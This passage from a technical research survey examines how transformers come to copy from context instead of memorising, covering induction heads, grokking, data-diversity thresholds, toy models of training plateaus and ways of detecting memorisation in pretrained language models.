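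Chan and colleagues then changed the training data to see which method a 12-layer transformer learned. In some inputs, which they call bursty, the query's character appeared three times among the eight pairs. A second character also appeared three times, so that the model could not just output the most frequent label. With more bursty inputs, the model copied better and memorised worse.

More characters also favoured copying. Chan and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. Memorising became slower partly because each character occurred less often, but even after the same number of exposures to each character, a model with 1,600 characters had memorised much less. Giving a character several possible labels, or using more varied drawings of it, also strengthened copying. Varied drawings make both copying and memorising harder,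 but apparently they hamper memorising more.

In all these experiments the characters were equally common, and no model kept both abilities. Models kept both when a few characters were common and most were rare. The balance was best when a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in many languages. With 1,600 characters, the most common one then makes up about 13% of the items, and the rarest less than 0.01%. The model memorised the common characters but not the rare ones, and could still copy labels for new ones. A language model could likewise memorise famous lines and copy random strings without switching from one method to the other.

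Aoyama and colleagues split burstiness in ordinary text into two quantities. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the input, the first quantity is how often A appears again, and the second is how often B follows it when it does. Both were low in inputs of only 32 tokens, where induction heads were weak or absent. They speculate that induction heads need values of about 0.1 to 0.2 for the first quantity and 0.1 to 0.15 for the second.

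How much the distance between repeats varies also matters. If the token to copy were always the same distance back, a model could learn to look that far back without matching any tokens. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) reports that whether a model learns this shortcut or an induction head depends on how varied the distances are in training. A model that switched from the shortcut to an induction head late in training would be moving from one rule to another, with no memorised strings involved.

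In one experiment with pairs, reported in *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), a circuit did memorise pairs in the weights during the first of several training phases. The networks tended to skip this phase when items of the query's class occurred more often in the input. Accuracy apparently kept rising in the later phases, which would mean that the network had not fully fitted its training data before it started to use the context.

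### Why memorising can prevent copying

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced the effects of burstiness, number of items and skewed frequencies in a small network with only attention heads. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) used an even simpler network, simple enough to write down equations for the competition between memorising and copying.

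The items are random lists of 63 numbers, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Every input contains 100 items from a set of $K$, and the query is always one of the 100. Each token holds both an item and its label, so the network doesn't need a previous-token head and a single attention layer is enough. A feed-forward network follows the attention layer.

The network memorised the labels and could not handle new pairs when the set had far fewer than about 10,000 pairs, but learned to copy without memorising when it had far more. Near the threshold, training runs that differed only in their random seed ended up with one solution or the other, rarely anything in between.

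One might suppose that the network copies when it runs out of room to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy argue that speed decides the outcome instead. In a simplified version of their model, the feed-forward part only memorises, the attention head only copies, and their logits add up. Two numbers describe the copying: $\beta$ is how sharply the head picks out the matching item, and $w$ is how strongly it passes on that item's label. Early in training they change at the rates

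$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the input and $c_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The important quantity is $c_1$, the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label. It starts at about 0.5. Once the memorising part gives the right label an average probability of 99%, $c_1$ is 0.01, and copying develops 50 times more slowly. If memorising becomes perfect, copying stops developing altogether because no error is left to correct.

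A larger training set takes longer to memorise, which gives the network more time to learn to copy. Near the threshold, the initial weights strongly affect which method develops first, and this explains why the outcomes split into two groups.

The loss of the error signal makes grokking unlikely unless the feed-forward part can never memorise perfectly. In that case, $c_1$ stays above zero, and the equations imply that the network always learns to copy eventually. A run with $c_1$ stuck near 0.01 could closely resemble grokking, with high accuracy on the training pairs and guesswork on new ones until a late jump in accuracy.

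### Markov chains and the threshold near 94

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies the same competition in a task closer to text prediction. A two-layer transformer has to predict each next state in sequences generated by Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a table with the probability of moving from any state to any other. The researchers drew $K$ of these tables at random, kept them fixed, and generated each training sequence from one of the $K$ chains.

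Suppose the current state is 3, and earlier in the sequence state 7 followed state 3 in eight cases out of ten. The network can then give 7 a probability of about 80%. This requires an induction head that averages over all earlier matches, and it works for any chain. Alternatively, the network can use the sequence to identify the chain, say the 41st, and retrieve from its weights what usually follows state 3 in that chain. This gives good predictions from a shorter sequence but fails on a new chain. Each method also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs and ignores which state follows which.

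| Number of chains | Strategies in order of appearance during training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | crude general method, crude memorising, full memorising |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | crude general method, copying, full memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | crude general method, copying |

Gibson and colleagues confirmed the memorising method by intervening in the network. Its second attention layer averages information over the whole sequence into a vector that identifies the chain. When they replaced this vector with one from a sequence generated by another chain, the network predicted as if the sequence came from that other chain.

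The threshold of 94 chains separates training runs by the diversity of their data. Copying ability plotted against the number of chains rises steeply at this threshold, much like a grokking curve, but the horizontal axis is data diversity, not training time. During any single run below the threshold, the network moves in the opposite direction to grokking, from a general (if crude) solution to a memorised one. None of the paths in the table leads from memorising to copying.

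To explain the sharp threshold, Gibson and colleagues treat the prediction as a mixture of the two circuits' predictions,

$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b.$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. Each circuit also receives an error signal proportional to its share of the mixture. A circuit with a small early lead therefore receives more of this signal, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

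They tested this account with two interventions. First, they scaled down the updates to the first layer's attention to the previous state, which slows the development of the copying circuit without changing what the network computes at any given weights. The threshold roughly doubled, to about 190 chains. Second, they gave the last feed-forward layer the true identity of the chain, which makes memorising faster. The threshold rose about tenfold, to around 900. The first result is more informative because the network's capacity to memorise was unchanged, so a capacity limit can't explain the shift.

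Memorising takes longer when there are more chains to store. Above the threshold, the time to form the copying circuit does not depend on the number of chains, but it increases with sequence length. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads.

Gibson and colleagues also trained 64 networks with different seeds at exactly 94 chains. If networks could grok this task, some should have memorised first and started to copy much later. Instead, each network either formed the copying circuit early or had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

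The upper threshold is less certain, because a network that seems to copy permanently might still memorise if it trained for longer. Gibson and colleagues estimated it from how long copying lasts, which grows roughly in proportion to $(7{,}000-K)^{-2}$. A network with 4,000 chains should therefore copy for about four times as long as one with 1,000. They attribute this threshold to a limit on how many chains the network can store, so capacity does matter, but only for whether copying lasts.

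### When a model stops copying

Chan and colleagues noticed in 2022 that some of their models lost part of an early tendency to copy and came to rely more on memorised labels. Singh and others reported in 2023 that in-context learning can disappear almost entirely if training continues long enough. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) based their explanation on a two-layer transformer trained on 12,800 Omniglot characters. Each input had only two labelled images, one of which always showed the query's character.

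The most useful test swaps the labels. If one character has the label 24 in training and another has 25, the test input labels the first 25 and the second 24. When the first character is the query, a model that copies from the input answers 25, and one that recalls the label from training answers 24. Early in training, the model mostly copied. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million sequences (roughly steps 94,000 to 625,000), and by the end the model answered with the training labels.

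The model's final strategy was to find the query's label wherever it appeared in the input and copy it, which uses both the weights and the context. It chose correctly in 98.7% of cases when the right label was present but next to the wrong image. When the label was missing, it did little better than chance, so the strategy was not ordinary memorising.

The heads in the second layer hardly changed during the switch. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, versions from after the initial plateau behaved nearly the same as before. In the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token began to attend to their own position instead. The two strategies therefore share components while competing to determine the output. Copying could not develop quickly by itself in these networks, because it relied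 on components that were also forming for the slower strategy. It did not appear if that strategy was already fully developed.

Copying persisted when one of the two labelled images was identical to the query, rather than a different drawing of the same character. Repeated text resembles this case because both occurrences of a token are identical, so these experiments may not mean that language models will lose the ability to copy text.

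A theory by Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explains some of this fading by the errors of the two methods. Their model chooses, for each input, whichever method should make the smaller error. If an item has occurred $N_x$ times and there are $C$ possible labels, the extra loss from relying on the weights is at most about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log N_x}{N_x}.$$

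With ten labels, the bound for memorising is about 0.21 nats after 100 occurrences and 0.004 after 10,000. Copying works from the first occurrence, but irrelevant labels in the input cause errors that more training can't remove. In one of their settings, a single wrong label among eight gives copying a loss of at least 0.028. The bound for memorising falls below this level by roughly 1,150 occurrences, so the model should then rely on its weights for that item.

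On this account, a model copies rare items first and may memorise them later, the opposite order to grokking. The result depends on the copying head having limited precision, since a head that picks out the right token more sharply makes smaller errors. Bryan Chan and colleagues also found cases in which copying persisted or existed alongside memorising, so copying does not always disappear. When they fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, to memorise certain data, its ability to learn from context declined.

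*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports earlier evidence of the same conflict in language models. Models that overfitted repeated text lost a disproportionate amount of their copying ability, and their induction heads weakened. In a two-layer model, a head that links particular tokens seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely.

The fading is similar to the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced in arithmetic, but they had to move the network to a smaller training set first, while copying can fade with the training data unchanged. Regularisation can even speed up the fading. Nguyen and Reddy's network lost its copying ability when weight decay was stronger in the attention head than in the feed-forward part. So whether weight decay favours the general solution depends on which components that solution uses.

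### The same race in arithmetic

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, attribute grokking in arithmetic to a similar race. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime, and recorded how many passes through the training data each took to generalise. To measure separately how fast the models memorise, they trained them on equally large tables with random answers.

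Larger models memorised faster. If $f$ is the size of the dataset in bits divided by the number of bits the model can store, the time to memorise was about

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\,e^{11.1 f}$$

passes. A model with room for twice the dataset needs about 3,100 passes, and one with room for ten times the dataset needs only 37. The time to generalise fell less steeply with size.

Small models therefore learned the rule before they could memorise the table, and generalised with no delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to store the table. Larger models memorised first and generalised later. The delay first became consistent near the model size at which memorising the table and learning the rule took equally long. Song and Ye predicted from these trends that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, no model size they tried showed a delay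 in all ten runs.

Their criterion for grokking is weak, however, since even a delay of a single pass counts if it occurs with every seed.

In both arithmetic and copying, what a network learns first depends on the relative speeds of memorising and learning the general solution. A network that memorises first still learns the rule later in arithmetic, but not in the Markov chain task with few chains. I think this is because of how well each solution fits the training data. The rule for division gives the correct answer to every training equation, and weight decay favours it. In the Markov chain task, the memorised tables predict the training sequences better than any estimate from the sequence alone, so copying wouldn't improve the predictions of a network that has memorised the tables.

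The copying task of Nanda and colleagues is more like arithmetic in this respect, because copying predicts the repeated tokens just as well as memorising does, and they used strong weight decay. Nguyen and Reddy normally used a weight decay of only $10^{-10}$, too weak to make a network replace one perfect solution with another. A good test would be to repeat Nguyen and Reddy's experiment with fewer than 10,000 pairs and much stronger weight decay on the feed-forward part. If the network then memorised first and copied later, this would be a second clear case of strict grokking in a copying task.

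### Which experiments meet the conditions for strict grokking

| Experiment | What the model can memorise | Order during training | Strict grokking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated stretches, 512 fixed sequences | whole sequences | memorises, then copies | yes |
| Repeated stretches, new sequences | nothing | learns to copy | no, there is no fixed training set |
| Repeated patterns from a small pool | the patterns | memorises | no late improvement within 20,000 steps |
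| Items and labels, well below 10,000 pairs | the labels | memorises | no late improvement |
| Items and labels, well above 10,000 pairs | the labels | learns to copy | no, it can label new items as soon as it fits the training set |
| Markov chains, below about 94 | the tables | crude general method, then memorises | no late improvement |
| Markov chains, about 94 to 7,000 | the tables | copies, then memorises | no, the order is reversed |
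| Omniglot characters, long training | the labels | copies, then relies on memorised labels | no, the order is reversed |
| Modular division, larger models | the equations | memorises, then learns the rule | yes if the delay is long, but this is not copying |

In the experiments with Markov chains and with items and labels, the finite training set consists of chains or pairs that recur, while the complete inputs are mostly new. A low loss on new inputs built from the same chains or pairs therefore does not rule out memorising. Detecting it requires testing the model on new chains or pairs.

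## Why copying can appear suddenly without prior memorisation

In the copying experiment by Nanda and colleagues, the loss dropped suddenly even though the transformer had nothing to memorise, so a plateau followed by a jump can occur without a switch away from memorised answers. A likely cause is that the parts of the copying circuit are useful only together. A record of the preceding token does little to lower the loss until a later head uses it, and that head needs the record to find the position to copy from. While both are weak, improving either one barely changes the loss, so training strengthens them slowly.

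### A product of three weights

Suppose a network's output is the product of three weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, the right output is 1, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each training step changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a = \eta\,(1-abc)\,bc,$$

and changes $b$ and $c$ in the same way. How fast a weight grows therefore depends on the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.1, that product is only 0.01. The table follows the weights with $\eta = 0.3$.

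| Step | Each weight | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.003 | 0.497 |
| 20 | 0.234 | 0.013 | 0.487 |
| 25 | 0.344 | 0.041 | 0.460 |
| 30 | 0.596 | 0.212 | 0.310 |
| 35 | 0.988 | 0.965 | 0.001 |

By step 25 each weight has more than tripled, but the loss has fallen by only 8%. Ten steps later, under the same training rule, the network has almost solved the task.

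If we fix one weight at 1 from the start, the product passes 0.96 after 13 steps instead of 35. If we fix two, it takes 9 steps and there is no plateau, because the loss falls fastest at the first step. Starting the weights at 0.05 would roughly double the wait, and if they started at exactly zero, they would never change.

### Supplying parts of the circuit

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* uses a similar toy model, with three vectors instead of three numbers, and tests the idea on a real circuit. A two-layer transformer receives two labelled handwritten characters, then one of them again, and must predict its label. The labels are random in every input, so the model has to copy the answer from the context.

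The model trained on a finite set of 78,400 sequences but did not memorise them first. During the plateau, its accuracy even on these training sequences was only about 50%. It had learned to give one of the two labels in the input, but not to pick the correct one. After the jump, it also did well on unfamiliar characters and on pairs of labels that the researchers had held back.

They then replaced chosen activations with ideal values throughout training, a method they call clamping, and let the network learn the rest. To keep the circuit simple, they left only one head active in the second layer.

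| What the researchers supplied | What the network had to learn | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | the whole circuit | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| attention to the preceding token | everything else | similar to the run with nothing supplied |
| the complete previous-token head | matching, and copying to the output | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| copying to the output | the previous-token head and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
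| the previous-token head and copying | matching | mostly smooth fall |
| the previous-token head and matching | copying to the output | smooth fall |

This is good evidence for the joint-parts account because the researchers intervened in the circuit's development rather than only observing which parts appeared together. The plateau nearly vanished when the network had only one part left to learn. However, the parts are not interchangeable, unlike the factors in the toy product. Perfect attention to the preceding token hardly helped by itself, presumably because the head must also pass on that token's information in a form the next layer can use.

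Copying the label to the output was a substantial part of the problem, though earlier work often treated it as easy. With more possible labels, the network took longer to learn copying but learned matching just as quickly. With more characters, it took longer to learn matching but not copying. A larger vocabulary might therefore delay the formation of induction heads in language models, which would fit Godey and Artzi's finding that an ordinary transformer struggled with a trivial copying task when the vocabulary had 512,000 symbols.

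### A plateau on fresh data

In Gopalani and Hu's main experiment, a one-layer transformer reads 16 numbers and outputs the first, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input that begins 3, 9, 12, 5, the output should begin 3, 12, 4, 0. The experiment used new lists at every training step and no weight decay.

The network soon gets the first output right, since this only requires copying one number from a fixed place. For the other outputs it mostly repeats itself, as in 3, 8, 8, 8. Within about the first 50 steps, the share of neighbouring outputs that are equal rises to about 80%, compared with about 6% in correct answers.

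The network's internal states also become repetitive. Gopalani and Hu measured the cosine similarity between the vectors at different output positions. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average, excluding the first output position, rose to about 0.95. When the vectors are this similar, the final layer can hardly produce different answers at different positions.

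Meanwhile, the attention pattern improves. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and let $\Omega$ be the set of pairs that the solution needs. Gopalani and Hu define their attention progress measure as

$$\text{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}.$$

The measure is the sum of the attention the network gives to the positions it should attend to, out of a total of 1. If there are two such positions and they receive 0.3 and 0.2, the measure is 0.5. Over the whole run it rose from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely changed, but the measure rose noticeably and the outputs became less repetitive.

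To test whether attention controls the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying it by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, and the similarity of the internal states peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau.

In another experiment, a new network started with the attention weights and embeddings of a trained one, and only its remaining layers were trained. It learned much faster, with no significant plateau. Starting with a trained feed-forward layer or trained embeddings instead left the plateau in place. So attention is the bottleneck in this task, and saying that "all parts must be in place" overstates the role of the other parts.

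When the network had to copy a list of 16 random numbers after a separator, the loss again dropped abruptly, and the outputs and internal states again became repetitive. But all these effects were weaker than in the addition task, or even than when the network had to reverse the list, and the plateau was very brief.

This is probably because the copying task was too easy to provide much evidence about induction heads. The number to copy is always the same distance back, so the network can find it by position alone.

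Language models also go through a repetitive stage, but very early in training. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity between the states at different output positions started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 by step 600. Lv and colleagues found the surge in copying at around step 28,600, so it seems unlikely that their models remained in this stage until then.

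### How attention starts to focus

A transformer usually begins training with its attention spread almost evenly across tokens. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects learning on a task in which only one token matters. The input is a list of $T$ random $d$-dimensional vectors, and the right answer is a fixed transformation of the last one. The model has to learn both the transformation and where to attend.

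At first the relevant token gets only $1/T$ of the attention, so most of what reaches the transformation is noise and it improves slowly. Attention has no useful signal at all until the transformation has begun to improve, because attending to the right token does not help a model that cannot use it. After that, better attention gives the transformation a cleaner signal, and a better transformation makes correct attention more valuable. This feedback ends the plateau. If the relevant token appears $B$ times in the input, the length of the plateau is roughly

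$$t_{\text{plateau}} \propto \frac{T\sqrt{d}}{B}.$$

Doubling the length of the list therefore doubles the wait. In an ordinary two-layer transformer trained on a more realistic version of the task, the wait also grew with the length, but more slowly, as the length to the power of 0.8.

An induction head needs two focused attention patterns. Zucchet and colleagues studied this case with a list of paired tokens followed by a query, where the model must output the query's partner. The time until accuracy reached 5% grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it nearly five times as long. Doubling the number of distinct tokens increased it by only about 73%. The two layers learned their attention patterns at the same time, in a single jump, and the researchers suspect that the layers' dependence on each other explains the steep growth.

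### Three numbers in a fixed order

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives a similar growth rate for a simplified transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The input is $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items repeated as the query. If each vector has 64 numbers, the model has 114,688 parameters, but the researchers proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe it throughout training, whatever its size.

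The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that each step uses the average gradient over every possible input, so there is no fixed training set. It also assumes that rotating all the items, or all the labels, would not change their distribution. A model trained in the usual way, on random batches, ended up with the structure the proof predicts.

Only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they form an induction head. The researchers call them $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for short:

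- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item just before it.
- $\beta$ makes the query attend to the label whose item matches it.
- $\gamma$ passes the label that the query attends to on to the output.

When the researchers froze the other 16 at zero, the three developed in almost the same way, and even slightly faster.

They then calculated how long each takes to exceed one half. They assumed that only these three can change, that training is continuous, that the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the query always matches the last pair. (The model can't use this last assumption, because the position vectors are random and contain no information about order.) Under these conditions $\gamma$ always exceeds one half first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The time for $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $N$, and the times for the other two grow with $N^2$.

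The order depends on what each part can do before the others exist. An untrained attention layer averages over everything in the context, and this average includes a little of the right label, so $\gamma$ is slightly useful by itself and grows first. The second layer can then start to match items, because even an untrained first layer passes each label a faint trace of its item. This trace shrinks as $N$ grows, and so does the benefit of using it, which is why $\beta$ takes so long. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, sharpening the first layer's attention helps immediately, so $\alpha$ grows quickly.

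Each part of an induction head is slightly useful on its own, which also explains how the circuit can develop from weights of exactly zero, whereas the toy product would stay at zero forever.

In this model, the first layer's attention to the preceding token sharpens last. This is surprising, because I argued earlier that circuits with several layers should tend to develop from shallow layers to deep ones. That tendency is therefore weaker than it seems, and the shallow-to-deep pattern that Lv and colleagues observed needs a more specific explanation than I gave.

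### Why longer contexts help in ordinary text

In both of these studies, a longer context greatly delays copying. Aoyama and colleagues found the reverse in ordinary text. According to their formula, doubling the context length reduces the training steps needed for induction heads to form by about 35%, though it raises the tokens needed by about 30%. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads did not form within a billion training tokens.

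The tasks differ in how many positions contribute to the loss. The simplified transformer learns from one prediction per input, the label of the final query, however many pairs come before it. A model trained on ordinary text learns from a prediction at nearly every position, so a longer passage gives it more to learn from at each step. Long passages also include easy cases, because the 50th token of a 2,048-token passage has only 49 tokens before it, just as it would in a short passage.

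A list of $N$ pairs always has one right label and $N-1$ wrong ones, so lengthening it only makes the right label harder to find. A longer passage of text also adds irrelevant tokens, but it repeats more names and phrases too. If $B$ rises along with $T$ in the formula for a single attention pattern, the delay need not grow.

The number of predictions is probably the more important difference. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the earlier onset to the number of tokens per step, and in their experiments more repetition at a fixed context length did not significantly change the onset. One could test this by training a model on lists of pairs, with several queries after each list, and varying the number of pairs and the number of queries separately. If I am right, more queries should make the jump happen earlier, and more pairs should still delay it.

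### When repetition speeds up copying

Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition makes the jump happen earlier in their task with pairs. When the query token appeared several times in the list, the model learned up to about four times faster. When two tokens served as the query more often than others across the training data, it learned up to about twice as fast. In both cases, they tested the model on inputs without the extra repetition.

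This doesn't directly contradict the result on ordinary text, because Zucchet and colleagues repeated the token that the model had to look up, whereas Aoyama and colleagues changed how many passages contained any repeated pair.

When the training lists contained too much repetition, the model learned a shortcut. If the query appears several times in a list, the model can often succeed by choosing the most frequent partner token, without finding the query. This works well in training but badly on lists without repeats. Even with large amounts of repetition, test accuracy began to rise late in training, which Zucchet and colleagues describe as similar to grokking. They think this happened because a few training lists had no repeats, so learning to find the query still helped somewhat in training.

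I would call this late generalisation to unfamiliar input, not strict grokking. The model first learned a rule that works on lists with repeats, and the test lists differ from most of the training lists. Something similar could have happened in Lv and colleagues' models if those models first learned to favour the most frequent continuations in a passage. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### A jump in the amount of data

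In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examine the previous-token head, which is half of the circuit. They trained a single attention layer to output the preceding token at each position, and varied the number of training sequences. They use a theory to calculate the most probable attention pattern, given the data and a preference for small weights.

Most transformers use softmax attention, in which the softmax function turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. With softmax attention, networks trained on few sequences attended evenly to the whole input. At about 300 sequences, the best pattern changed abruptly to copying, and the loss dropped with it. With linear attention, a simpler variant without softmax, the attention layer contributed nothing at 20 sequences and attended evenly at 100. The copying pattern gradually took over between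 about 300 and 800 sequences.

Physicists call the abrupt kind of change a first-order phase transition. Freezing water is a familiar example, because there is no stable state halfway between liquid and ice. We can picture the possible attention patterns as a landscape with two valleys, one for nearly even attention and one for copying, where the deepest point is the most probable pattern. Adding data deepens the copying valley. When it becomes the deeper of the two, the most probable pattern switches abruptly to copying, although neither valley has moved far. With linear attention, the most probable pattern instead shifts continuously as data is added.

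The theory closely matched networks trained in the usual way. But with linear attention, some runs got stuck in a worse solution, and the reported results include only the runs that reached the best one.

The jump appears between separate networks trained on different amounts of data, not during one training run. The same is true of the threshold of 94 Markov chains found by Gibson and colleagues. Lavie and colleagues also simplify the problem considerably by studying a single layer that is given the right answer at every position and can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. It is not yet known whether the jump also occurs in a complete two-layer induction head.

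Lavie and colleagues conclude that softmax attention gives no observable signal that would allow the jump to copying to be predicted. This is compatible with the gradual progress that Gopalani and Hu measured, because a sharp threshold in the amount of data can coexist with gradual progress over the steps of a single run. Gopalani and Hu also used linear attention in their main experiment, for which Lavie and colleagues predict gradual change. They found plateaus and repetitive outputs with softmax attention as well, but their clearest evidence of hidden progress comes from linear attention, which most language models do not use.

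The simplified induction head gives some evidence that part of a softmax model can make progress during the plateau before this is visible in its attention pattern. When the list is long, $\gamma$ exceeds one half long before the circuit works.

### What this predicts differently from grokking

In strict grokking, a model on the plateau gets its training examples right and new examples wrong. If the plateau instead comes from parts that are useful only together, the model should get both wrong, and both should improve at the same time. The experiments fit this prediction. Gopalani and Hu's training and test curves coincided, and in the task with labelled characters, even training accuracy was stuck at 50%.

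The joint-parts account also predicts hidden progress during the plateau, like the tripling of the weights in the toy product. Such progress does not rule out grokking, because it also occurred in modular addition, but in that case the training loss was already low.

If a plateau occurs because parts of the copying mechanism are missing, supplying one of them should shorten it, and weight decay should not be necessary. If memorised answers cause the delay, weakening them should help. Both causes could operate in the same run. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 512 fixed sequences, the induction heads may have taken a while to form because their parts depend on each other, while memorised answers kept the training loss low.

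The joint-parts account needs an extra assumption to explain the late jump in pre-training, because simple induction heads probably formed in those models tens of thousands of steps earlier. Matching several tokens over a long distance may require further parts that, again, help only in combination. That would make a second plateau plausible, but the experiments described here all involve simpler forms of copying.

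The two accounts still predict different results for Lv and colleagues' models at 10 billion tokens, just before the jump. Models that were grokking should have completed repeated strings much better in passages they had trained on than in new ones, whereas models missing part of a circuit should have done equally badly on both.

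## Detecting delayed generalisation when each text is seen once

Testing whether a model completes repeated strings better in passages it has trained on than in new ones requires comparable sets of both. Pre-training on web text has no such split.

Since 2025, two groups have proposed substitutes. One treats a low and stable loss on a training text as a sign that the model has memorised it. The other sorts test sentences by whether their key phrase occurred in the training text.

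### Low loss as a sign of memorising

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each of its layers has many small feed-forward networks (experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The study used ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) about 120,000 steps apart, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000. For each of four domains (maths, code, commonsense and organic chemistry), it used 10,000 training texts and a set of benchmark questions.

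Let $\ell_i(t)$ be the loss on text $i$ at step $t$, and $T$ the last checkpoint. Li and colleagues count the text as memorised from the first step after which, at every checkpoint,

$$\ell_i(t) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\ell_i(t) - \ell_i(T)| \le \delta.$$

They set $\delta$ to 0.05 nats and chose $\varepsilon$ separately for each domain so that 20–25% of the texts counted as memorised before the last checkpoint. Because $\varepsilon$ was chosen to produce this share, the share is not a finding about how much the model memorises.

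The threshold is also high. They varied $\varepsilon$ between 1.5 and 2.0 nats in a robustness check on the chemistry texts. At a loss of 1.5 nats, the model gives the right token a typical probability of 22%, and random sampling would reproduce the next 32 tokens about once in $10^{21}$ attempts. A formulaic text can easily reach this loss without the model having stored it.

The model may not have trained on the text yet. If the samples come from random points in the training order, the model had not yet seen more than 99% of them at step 5,000, or about two thirds at step 370,000. Li and colleagues concede that the loss on a text can converge before the model reaches it. They attribute this to the model interpolating or combining what it has already learned, and add that earlier work might have called it generalisation, which seems the better term.

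Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They count a sequence as memorised only if the final model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. They left out passages that repeat themselves, because a model could complete these by copying. They also compared the memorised sequences with others that occur about as often in the training data but that the model can't reproduce, so low loss caused only by how often a sequence occurs would show up in both groups.

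In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the loss on frequently repeated sequences that the model eventually memorised had diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256. The loss on memorised sequences with at most five copies had diverged by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost twice the share in the controls. Its score on BLiMP, a standard grammar test, reached its first plateau around the same time.

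So language models do memorise some texts early, before or while they learn basic grammar. This makes memorisation, the first stage of grokking, possible in pre-training. It doesn't show the second stage, delayed generalisation, because the memorised sequences are not examples of a task that the model later solves by rule. The groups are also small, with 32 sequences each.

### How sorting by time creates a jump

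Li and colleagues grouped the training texts by the step at which they counted as memorised, and the benchmark questions by the step from which the model almost always answered them correctly. They then paired the groups by meaning. A separate model turned each text and question into a vector, and an algorithm chose the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, the conference version of the paper, give the delays for four pairs in maths:

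| Training texts memorised at step | Paired questions answered correctly from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

They call this local grokking because each group of data has its own delay. In their plots, the loss on the training group is already flat when accuracy on the paired questions rises sharply.

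But the sorting would produce such plots even if nothing abrupt happened. Suppose the model learns to answer 1,000 questions at evenly spread times, so that overall accuracy rises in a straight line. If we pick out the questions it learned at step 490,000, accuracy on this group goes from nearly 0 to nearly 100% at that step. The loss on a group memorised at step 125,000 is flat from then on because a flat loss was the condition for inclusion in the group.

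The delays are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues concentrated on texts that the model memorised early, since these leave more later checkpoints to observe. Pairing the four training groups with checkpoints picked at random from the ten would give an average delay of about 366,000 steps, compared with 335,000 in the table.

The order of the pairs is better evidence of a connection, because texts memorised later go with questions learned later. Four pairs would fall in this order by chance only once in 24 times. But difficulty could explain the order just as well. Hard texts probably resemble hard questions, and the model would take longer to learn both even if neither helped with the other.

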